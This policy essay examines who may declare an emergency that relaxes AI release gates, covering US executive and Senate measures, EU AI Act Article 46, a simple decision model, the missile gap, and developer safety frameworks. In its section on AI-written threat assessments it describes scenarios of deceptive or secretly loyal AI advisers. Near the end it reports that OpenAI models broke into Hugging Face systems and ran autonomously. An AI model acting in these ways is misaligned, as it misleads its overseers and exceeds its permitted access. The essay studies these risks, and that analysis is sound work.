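# Who may declare the emergency that relaxes an AI release gate

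## What an AI release gate is and how an emergency could relax it

An AI release gate is a check that a developer must complete before releasing an AI model. The check may be safety tests, a period in which a government agency examines the model, or both. Gates mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software may do damage as soon as outsiders get hold of it. Laws often define these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in SB 1047, a California bill. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts such a threshold only as a first screen, because developers can arrange training to stay below it, better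 algorithms get more out of the same compute, and fine-tuning after the main training run can add abilities without crossing it.

A release gate takes time to complete, and an emergency may not allow for that. For example, a hospital network under attack might want a new model that repairs software flaws while the model's own tests are still running. Somebody then has to decide whether the situation is serious enough to release the model early. An emergency trigger is the rule that sets who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and with what effect on the gate. The person or body whose declaration activates the trigger is the declarant. The choice of declarant is important because a declarant may have its own reasons for wanting the model released. Few AI rules contain an emergency trigger, so most experience with such triggers comes from other fields and applies only partly to AI.

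### The main kinds of gate

A developer can set its own release gate by writing a safety framework. In it, the company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, commits to testing new models for them, and describes the safeguards it will have in place before release. The company also judges the test results and can amend the framework. An emergency clause would therefore be an exemption the company grants itself, unless a law holds the company to the framework.

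The United States federal government runs a second kind of gate, a voluntary review. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a framework for reviewing the strongest ones. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. An unsigned draft had set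 the period at 90 days, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although commentators usually describe them as a period before release. It sets no interval between that day and public release. It also rules out reading Section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

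The order contains no emergency clause or waiver. On paper it needs neither, because a developer who believes that an emergency justifies immediate release can decline the review. In practice, developers seem to have had less freedom to decline. According to De Mooy, the process in its first eight weeks had no published criteria or defined timelines and relied on government pressure, and the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. During that period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy argues that the episode showed nobody had defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when the time runs out. She proposes that the framework set a maximum period, after which release would be the default, so that officials who wanted a longer restriction would have to name a legal authority for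 it.

The White House had by then decided to keep the framework secret, and it was still unpublished on October 13. That day, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the open questions. Conner's title describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. If that description is right, officials probably also have an unwritten power to relax the gate. Officials who can informally prolong a review can also cut it short for one developer and not for another without declaring an emergency, so outsiders would have no declaration to examine.

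Bills in Congress would create a third kind of gate, which would bind the developer by law. Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in it. A developer would have to supply code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on request. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

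Hawley's bill would require a developer to participate in the programme before deploying a model, but not to obtain a passing result. The programme would produce a formal report on each system's risks, but no provision makes deployment depend on the report's contents or sets a minimum waiting period. How long the gate delays a model would therefore depend largely on what the Secretary of Energy counts as participation. The bill defines deployment broadly to include any release, sale or other provision of access outside the developer's custody, so lending a model to a single electricity company during an attack would count.

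The operative sections of S. 2938, as Hawley introduced it, contain no waiver and give neither the Secretary nor the President the power to exempt a model in an emergency. The only time limit is a sunset clause that ends the whole programme after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Senator Mark Warner's US Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. The definition covers models capable of tasks that would seriously endanger the country's security, its economic security, or people's health or safety. A new board would work out how to test for these capabilities. A provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to such a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into commerce.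 The tests would inform security guidance that the developer need not follow, and nothing in Section 3, which contains the access requirement, lets the agency forbid the release once the period is over.

Section 3 contains no waiver either, but its right to cure could sometimes have a similar effect. The Attorney General must give a developer seven days' notice before starting an enforcement action, and the developer can come into compliance by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. On this reading, a developer that released a model early, citing an emergency, could supply it for some days, withdraw it when the notice arrived and avoid the fine. A large developer might instead pay the fine, which starts at $100,000 a day, or $2.1 million for three weeks of unlawful availability. In either case, no one outside the company would have judged whether the emergency was real.

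Even without a waiver, Congress could amend the law, or a developer could break it and argue necessity afterwards. But neither bill names a person who can decide to relax the gate in a crisis or sets the conditions for that decision in advance.

### Relaxing and tightening emergencies

A relaxing emergency shortens, waives or postpones the checks in a release gate, while a tightening emergency lets an authority restrict or stop a model, even one that has passed every check. In an example of tightening, the US government used an export control order to bring about a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026.

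An emergency can be a reason to restrict an AI model or to release one before it has been tested, and a single event can be a reason to do both. Suppose criminals use one company's model to attack water utilities. A government might want to switch that model off and also let the utilities' engineers use a rival company's untested model. A statute that let an official "take necessary measures regarding frontier models in an emergency" would not make clear whether it authorised the first act, the second, or both.

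A developer normally loses money under a tightening order, so it has every reason to dispute the facts behind the order. Under a relaxing declaration the developer gains, and the people who bear the added risk are mostly members of the public who do not know about the decision and have no standing in it. A relaxing declaration may therefore meet no organised opposition. A mistaken relaxation can also be harder to undo, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. An authority that wrongly stopped a model can let it run again, although customers will have suffered in the meantime. Experience with tightening powers can therefore show how fast an official can act, but it is poor evidence of how carefully the same official would relax a gate.

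### The parts of a trigger, and Article 46 of the EU AI Act

An emergency trigger has six parts, and a drafter who leaves one out hands the matter to whoever applies the rule.

- **Declarant:** the person or body that may declare the emergency.
- **Criterion:** the state of affairs that must exist, such as an imminent threat to life.
- **Evidence:** what the declarant must show, and to whom, before acting.
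- **Effect on the gate:** which checks fall away, for which models and for which users.
- **Duration:** how long the relaxation lasts, and whether anyone can renew it.
- **Review:** who can examine the declaration afterwards and reverse it.

The parts depend on one another. A loose criterion does less harm if the declaration lapses after a week, and a declarant with a stake in the outcome is less worrying if a body with no stake must review the evidence soon afterwards.

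The EU AI Act, which is already in force, has a provision that can relax a release gate. The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk based on their use. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets an authority permit a system before that assessment is complete. The European Commission's *Recital 130*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, explains that rapid availability of a new technology "may be crucial for health and safety of persons", for the environment and for society as a whole.

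A market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, ordinarily declares the emergency. The European Commission recital lists the exceptional reasons that qualify: public security, danger to people's lives or health, harm to the environment, and the safety of important industrial sites and infrastructure. A cyberattack on a power grid would fit the last of these fairly well. The list does not include commercial advantage or competition with another country, though an advocate might try to argue that such competition is a matter of public security. The declaration allows a provider to place the system on the market, or a user to put it into service, without a completed assessment.

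Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route. In duly justified situations they may put a specific high-risk system into service without the market surveillance authority's permission, provided that they request it during or after the use and without undue delay. The body that wants the system therefore decides, at first, that the emergency exists. This route lacks a second key, the required agreement of another body before a declaration takes effect, because the market surveillance authority becomes involved only when the system is already running. Some of the consequences may be irreversible by the time that independent authority looks at the case.

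The only standard of evidence the European Commission recital sets for the urgent route is "duly justified". It gives no period for the authorisation and omits the steps for notification and objection, which are in the article itself. The recital limits the urgent route to "a specific high-risk AI system", so a police force could not use it to exempt a whole class of products.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left Article 46 unchanged and kept August 2, 2026 as the general date from which the Act applies. But it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers. Those sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that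 are regulated products or safety components of them. The amendment did not postpone Section 5, which covers conformity assessment. The most natural reading is that Article 46 has applied since August 2026, but the duties it relaxes do not yet bind anyone. Authorities have therefore had little reason to use it, and its text is better evidence of how legislators think such a clause should look than of how it works.

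The postponement relaxed the gate far more than any Article 46 authorisation could. European Union legislators justified it by pointing to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They used the ordinary legislative procedure and declared no emergency.

Article 46 relaxes the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. The Act covers general-purpose models separately, in Chapter V, which sets different duties. A frontier model does not itself undergo a conformity assessment, so Article 46 becomes relevant only when someone builds the model into a system with a high-risk use, such as a tool that sorts emergency calls.

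Even then, the body that declares the emergency may not be a national authority. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions include systems in regulated products, systems in critical infrastructure, and systems that law-enforcement authorities provide. For the rest, the AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority. It is also responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires, though it must entrust the work to outside assessment bodies. So it seems that one office could both be responsible for the gate and exempt a developer from it, although the amending regulation does not mention Article 46 and the point is open to argument.

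### The case for a relaxing clause, and two ways to go wrong

The main argument for a relaxing clause is that defenders may need a model before its testing ends. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and if attackers already have a comparable tool, testing prolongs the time defenders must work without one. Executive Order 14409 reflects this concern. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and it creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute the repairs.

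Another argument for an emergency clause is that, without one, officials facing a serious enough threat will probably find a way round the gate anyway, by declining to enforce it or by stretching some other power. With a clause, a named official at least has to declare the emergency and give reasons, which a court or legislature can later examine. The objection is that a clause also makes relaxing the gate respectable, so a developer that would hesitate to break the law may readily apply for an exemption.

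The hospital needs access for its own engineers, and a developer can provide that without releasing the model to everyone. The trusted partners in the executive order receive models this way. A clause permitting limited supply to named defenders would meet most of the need with far less risk, which weakens the defensive argument for waiving a gate before general release. Limited supply is still a form of release, though, and Hawley's US Senate bill would forbid any developer outside the programme from providing it. The duty in Warner's US Senate bill applies when a model is introduced "into interstate or foreign commerce", and it is unclear whether a loan to a few utilities would qualify.

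Any trigger can fail in two ways. In a false declaration, the declarant relaxes the gate without an emergency serious enough to justify it, and the public needlessly bears the risk of an untested model. In a missed emergency, the threat is real but nobody relaxes the gate, and people suffer harm that the model would have prevented. Safeguards against one error tend to increase the other. For example, requiring stronger evidence will stop some false declarations but delay some true ones.

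A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let p be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the emergency is real. Let F be the expected cost of a false declaration, and M the expected cost of a missed emergency after subtracting the risk that the untested model would bring even then. A declaration is worth making if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

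If a false declaration and a missed emergency would be equally harmful, the declarant should act once an emergency is more likely than not. If a false declaration would do four times as much harm, the probability of an emergency has to reach 80 percent. Publishing a model's weights increases the harm from a false declaration because nobody can take them back, while supplying the model to a few defenders under supervision reduces it. The same evidence might then justify the limited supply but fall well short of justifying publication.

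Nobody can measure F or M precisely for a model whose testing is unfinished, since the tests exist to estimate F. Hindsight will not always help either. If an untested model turns out to be harmless, a false declaration leaves no trace, and after a missed emergency nobody can be sure that the model would have worked. The threshold is also only as accurate as the values of F and M used to calculate it. Both are losses to society as a whole, but a declarant who bears a small part of F, or who profits from the release whether or not the emergency is real, will accept a much lower probability.

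<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the research notes record that the tool barred an Article 46 page and looking for it elsewhere. I therefore left out the Mishcon de Reya, Osborne Clarke and Prighter copies, and with them the details of Article 46's notification and objection steps. These can be added if you confirm that the copies may be used. The brief's 45-day figure for Warner's bill is left out, because no page supplied here supports it. -->

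## Why a declarant may overstate or create urgency

A declarant that profits from an early release may accept weaker evidence of an emergency than the public would, and may also try to make the evidence look stronger than it is. A small numerical model with illustrative values shows that a declarant can accept weaker evidence without being dishonest.

### A model of the decision to declare

Let p again be the probability that the emergency is real. If it is real, releasing the AI model early averts a loss L. Early release also causes an expected harm H, because the skipped tests might have found something dangerous, and the public bears that risk whether or not the emergency is real. On average society gains p × L and loses H, so it should declare when:

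p > H / L

This agrees with the earlier rule, p > F / (F + M). A false declaration harms society by H and a missed emergency harms it by L − H, so substituting these for F and M gives H / L. With H = 20 and L = 100, in any unit, society's threshold is 20 percent.

The declarant has its own gains and losses. Suppose it bears a share a of the harm H and a share b of the loss L, and also makes a private gain G from the early release, such as extra revenue, even if the emergency turns out to be false. It comes out ahead when:

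p > (aH − G) / (bL)

A developer that bears a tenth of both the harm and the loss (a = b = 0.1) and gains G = 1.5 has a threshold of (2 − 1.5) / 10, or 5 percent. If G reaches 2, the gain covers the developer's share of the harm, so the developer will declare however weak the evidence is.

With no private gain, this developer would have the same 20 percent threshold as society, even though it bears only a small share of the harm, because it bears an equally small share of the loss. But when the shares are small, a modest gain outweighs them. If the developer bore half of both the harm and the loss, the same gain of 1.5 would lower its threshold only to 17 percent. This is an argument for making developers liable for more of the harm.

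A reviewer may instead be too cautious. Suppose the reviewer is an official whom the public blames for every bad release but only sometimes for an emergency that dragged on, so that a = 1, b = 0.5 and G = 0. The official waits until p reaches 40 percent. When p is 30 percent, the official refuses a release that would have brought society a net 10 on average. When p is 10 percent, the developer declares an emergency and society loses a net 10 on average, the same amount it forgoes when the official refuses at 30 percent.

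Delay raises everyone's threshold for declaring an emergency. If officials deliberate while an attack does most of its damage, early release might avert a loss of only 40 instead of 100. Society's threshold then rises to 50 percent, so a 30 percent probability no longer justifies release, though it would have on the first day. The cautious official's threshold rises to 100 percent, so an official who waits for better evidence may never declare an emergency.

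The model allows only full release or none, although supplying only a few defenders would lower H. It also leaves out reputation. A developer that raises a false alarm may find officials sceptical of its next warning, even if that emergency is real. G may be votes or a larger budget for an official rather than money, and outsiders may be unable to estimate it. The model adds up harm and benefit without distinguishing who receives each. Most importantly, it treats p as known to everyone, but in practice somebody has to estimate p, and a party that wants the release can try to influence the estimate.

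### Four routes to false urgency

The most direct way to obtain the relaxation is to overstate the threat. Urgency that someone invents or exaggerates for this purpose is manufactured urgency. A claimant seldom needs to invent a threat. It can describe what an adversary could do as if the adversary were about to do it, or quote the top of a range and leave out the rest. It can also describe a real threat accurately but exaggerate what the AI model would do about it. This overstates L, the loss that the release would avert, which may be far smaller than the damage an attack is causing.

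A claimant can also create self-created urgency, which is real time pressure that results from its own delay, choices or announcements. For example, a developer might begin its tests late, promise customers a date, and then ask for a waiver because the tests will not finish in time. A government agency could create similar pressure by understaffing its review team. The reviewer has to ask how the deadline arose, as some procurement rules already require, because checking that it exists will not expose the problem. Refusing the waiver is not always right, though, because if an agency's negligence has left hospitals without protection, a refusal mainly harms the patients.

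Rivals can create urgency together by citing each other's haste. If one laboratory shortens its tests because a competitor seems close to release, the competitor may hear of this and shorten its own, confirming the first laboratory's fear. Each can then truthfully cite the other's conduct, which some company safety frameworks already let a developer take into account. An authority that hears from only one laboratory will see genuine outside pressure, and must examine both to see that they are creating it together.

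Finally, the authority may rely on evidence from the party that wants the waiver. This is hard to avoid, because a developer usually knows more about its unreleased model than anyone else does. The developer's figures may all be correct and still mislead, for instance if it reports the flaws that its model repaired but omits the repairs that broke something else. Even if the authority had perfectly balanced incentives and applied the correct threshold, it would then be using an inaccurate value of p.

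### The missile gap, 1957–61

In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, much faster than the United States was. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. But the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union in those years, as Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

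US agencies pooled their views in National Intelligence Estimates, where each could record a dissent. In an internal history, the CIA (1970) conceded that the estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet missile prospects and that analysts did not discover the error until 1961. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-published collection, Bird and Bird compare what the armed services believed in 1960. The corrected estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), still includes an Air Force dissent. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the actual number of deployed Soviet ICBMs at four.

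| Who made the estimate | When | Soviet ICBM force | Date it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies jointly | December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | CIA |
| Agencies jointly | February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 | CIA |
| Air Force | 1960 | About 200 missiles | Mid-1961 | Bird and Bird |
| Army and Navy | 1960 | About 50 missiles | Mid-1961 | Bird and Bird |
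| Agencies jointly | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 | State Department |
| Air Force, dissenting | September 1961 | About 50 launchers | Mid-1961 | State Department |

Some of these figures count missiles and others count launchers, so they are not strictly comparable, and accounts differ on the dates. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, gives the first estimate as 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets hurried. According to Kaplan, no solid evidence supported the number. Air Force analysts had previously predicted 500 Soviet bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, they predicted 500 missiles instead.

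The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force, because it justified a large American one. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for the same budget, used the same data and arrived at a quarter of its figure for mid-1961. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the lower figure seriously, partly because the motive behind it seemed so obvious, yet it was the more accurate of the two. Asking what a source stands to gain is sensible, but it does not establish the true number.

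Budget rivalry explains why the services' estimates differed, but not why they were all too high. Even the Army and Navy, which benefited from low estimates, expected about twelve times the number of missiles that Day counts. The CIA history attributes the shared error mostly to a lack of evidence. Analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them. The agencies could not watch most of the Soviet Union, so they also decided that finding no missile bases did not show there were none. Most of those who overestimated may well have been sincere.

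The public debate then made a weak estimate look firm. The agencies mostly projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and critics compared that with the number the United States planned to build. According to the Arms Control Association article, the Defense Department did not introduce an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably build until January 1960. John F. Kennedy, running for president that year, preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he heard from the administration, and told voters that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

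Some of the evidence came from people with a direct commercial interest. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. Symington took him to see Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. As Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird describes, Dulles had the claim investigated, and investigators found no sign of more than six ICBM tests. They suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy a hundred missiles. He was right about that, but the deployment forecast was wrong, not the count of tests.

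The analysts at RAND, a research institute that the Air Force sponsored, had no such product to sell. They even tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. But after 1958 they received intelligence estimates only from the Air Force, so they did not know that other services expected as few as 50. Their careful method could not make up for one-sided evidence. A reviewer of AI models who sees only a developer's test results would be in a similar position.

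The Soviet Union helped to exaggerate its own strength. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and when his son asked him why, he replied that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. His boasts made the American advocates of a larger missile force more credible. In September 1961, after most agencies had accepted the lower count, the Air Force dissent in the State Department text still cited the Soviets' "sense of urgency" as a reason to expect faster deployment. An AI laboratory that boasts to investors about its next model could unintentionally help a rival argue for a waiver.

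Satellite photographs did the most to settle whether there was a missile gap. According to Bird and Bird, the CIA programme's first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. Analysts needed wide coverage because showing that missiles were absent meant checking every place they might have been. President Dwight Eisenhower had doubted the gap for some time, but he kept the U-2 flights secret from Congress and so could not use his best evidence to answer his critics.

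The missile gap is a useful analogy for a release gate because it shows how interests and secrecy can shape an estimate, but it involved no waiver or formal declaration of emergency. It also lasted four years, whereas an official deciding on an early release may have a few days. Claims about a rival's unreleased AI model may also be harder to check, because missiles needed launch sites that a satellite could photograph, while a model is a set of files on computers that may look like any others. Once the rival releases the model, outsiders can test it directly.

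### Threat assessments written by AI

An official facing a possible emergency may ask an AI system to summarise the incident reports and estimate how serious the threat is. If the system overstates the threat, it can mislead any kind of declarant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10 percent but the system's summary gives 30 percent. An official whose threshold is 20 percent, as society would want, will declare wrongly, and correcting the official's incentives will not prevent this.

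Such a summary could be wrong for ordinary reasons. The system works from documents its operator supplies, much as RAND worked from the Air Force's estimates. The company that sells the system might also be the one asking for the waiver. If the developer, the ministry and an independent reviewer all use the same system, they may repeat the same error and mistake their agreement for confirmation. Two reviewers who are each wrong in 20 percent of cases will both be wrong in only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but in 20 percent if they both adopt the same summary.

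Someone could also deliberately use an AI system to argue for an emergency. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current systems are. In the first experiment, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Among the human persuaders, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

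The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving them false information.

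The finding applies most directly to a developer that uses AI to argue for a waiver of the release gate. A duty officer with an hour to decide cannot check 37 claims, so a limit on the length of emergency submissions might help, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test one. Their participants were online volunteers discussing public policy. Officials assessing a threat may be harder to persuade, because they have colleagues, secret information and responsibility for the result. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, but that would be too late to prevent a mistaken emergency release.

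Other concerns about AI advice come from scenarios, which describe how an adviser could go wrong but do not establish how likely that is. No experiment has shown them happening in a government. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), imagines an American company that finds signs of deception in its most advanced model while a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one of its two endings, the company continues despite these signs, and officials come to rely on advice from a later model that has goals of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to one person or a small group. If such a system drafted threat assessments, it could exaggerate a danger whenever an emergency would benefit that person or group.

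### Three test cases

Declarants differ in what they know and what they stand to gain, so one that handles a real attack well may handle a commercial request badly. Three invented cases help compare them.

In Case A, attackers are disrupting hospitals through a flaw in widely used software, and independent investigators have confirmed the attack. A developer has an unreleased model that could help engineers find and repair the flaw, but its release tests need three more weeks. Nobody doubts the emergency, but it is uncertain how much the model would help and whether the engineers can use it without a general release. If giving the model only to the engineers reduced H from 20 to 5 and still averted the whole loss of 100, society's threshold would fall to 5 percent. The main danger would then be that the declarant took too long.

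**Case B: an unverified report of a rival's model.** This case most resembles the missile gap. A single-source intelligence report claims that a rival state is about to deploy a model with powerful cyber capabilities. Some officials want to release a domestic model before testing is complete so the country does not fall behind. The report is secret, so few people can examine it, and the agency that produced it may gain from being believed. Even if the report is accurate, it is unclear what loss an early release would prevent.

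**Case C: a commercial launch date.** A developer has announced a launch date, but its tests have overrun, so it asks for a waiver, arguing that the country would lose its lead in AI if the release were delayed. The deadline is real, but the developer created it. If a few weeks' delay would cause society a harm of 10 while skipping the tests would cause an expected harm of 20, the threshold is 200 percent, and no evidence could justify the release. The developer might still ask for the waiver because it would itself gain from the release. It would also have a reason to point to a rival's model and present its request as case B, since an official can easily find out who set a launch date but may be unable to check a secret report.

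## Declaration by the developer

Unlike the developer in Case C, which has to ask someone else for a waiver, a developer that sets its own release gate can grant itself one. Several companies have written clauses describing when they might do so, and these mostly concern a rival's conduct rather than an attack or a disaster.

### Clauses in company frameworks

Anthropic (2023) included an emergency clause in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. But Anthropic wrote that it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it applied only if AI would help stop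 the catastrophe.

The clause does not specify who may declare the emergency. It appears under the procedure for updating the policy, so the board of directors would presumably decide, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic would act only "in consultation with governmental authorities" and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible". Consultation would not let a government veto the decision. The clause also has no expiry date.

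Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the same policy that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By version 2.2, from May 2025, it had changed its approach. Another footnote covers the case where a rival passes a dangerous capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

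OpenAI announced a similar clause in April 2025, writing that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The framework goes further than the announcement by covering a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous system, so a model that was never released could count.

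Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. The clause does limit a race to weaken safeguards, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But both could lower them to just above those of a third company that followed no such rule, and OpenAI itself would judge whether its safeguards were still stronger. Anthropic's 2025 footnote set no minimum level of safeguards.

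In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dropping the general commitment to pause. The company now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two competitive situations. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. If it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

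Anthropic needs stronger evidence to be bound by its promise than to be released from it. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead takes effect only if the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, but it lapses as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a lead. The policy does not define a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it makes competition, the industry's normal condition, a standing reason not to pause, without anyone having to declare an emergency. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the rewrite noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones, and accepted that the company was responsible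 for the impression that the policy was more binding than it was.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, keeps the wording about a significant lead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make most decisions based on a risk report. If a major part of the reasoning is that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the report must compare their models and safeguards with Anthropic's, and the board and the Trust must both approve it. The Trust's approval is the closest any of these clauses comes to requiring a second party's consent, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

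| Framework | Evidence required | Who decides | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A "compelling case" for emergency action | Presumably the board | Governments, and the public where possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | No standard given | The board, after consulting the Trust | The public, before the change takes effect |
| OpenAI (2025) | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's conduct | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The public |
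| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | The board, the Trust and staff, and the public through a risk report with redactions |

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. OpenAI's framework says the group cannot "filibuster".

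Other developers have looser versions of the same idea. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a rival's release could relax Meta's gate automatically, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one that enables the scenario. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework is closest to Case A, because it raises the possibility of releasing a model with a high risk of cyber misuse if the model would help defenders more than attackers. None of these passages identifies who would make the declaration, sets a standard of evidence or requires the company to announce that it has relied on them.

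A law that enforces a company's safety plan may not cover these clauses. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its duties under Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly addresses statutes such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Either company could therefore relax its voluntary gate without necessarily breaking the law.

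### Relaxation without a declaration

A company that judges its own tests can relax its gate without using any of these clauses, for instance by allowing less time for testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke responded that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported.

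These accounts come largely from unnamed insiders, and a shorter test is not necessarily worse, since OpenAI has automated part of its testing. But the Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for tests, so an outsider could not have shown that a one-week test broke a rule.

A developer can also read its own rule narrowly. In February 2026 safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate alone for extended periods, which it said the model had not shown. In July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reportedly operated on their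 own for days. That does not prove OpenAI misread its framework in February. But OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the rule, so the experts had nowhere to take their complaint.

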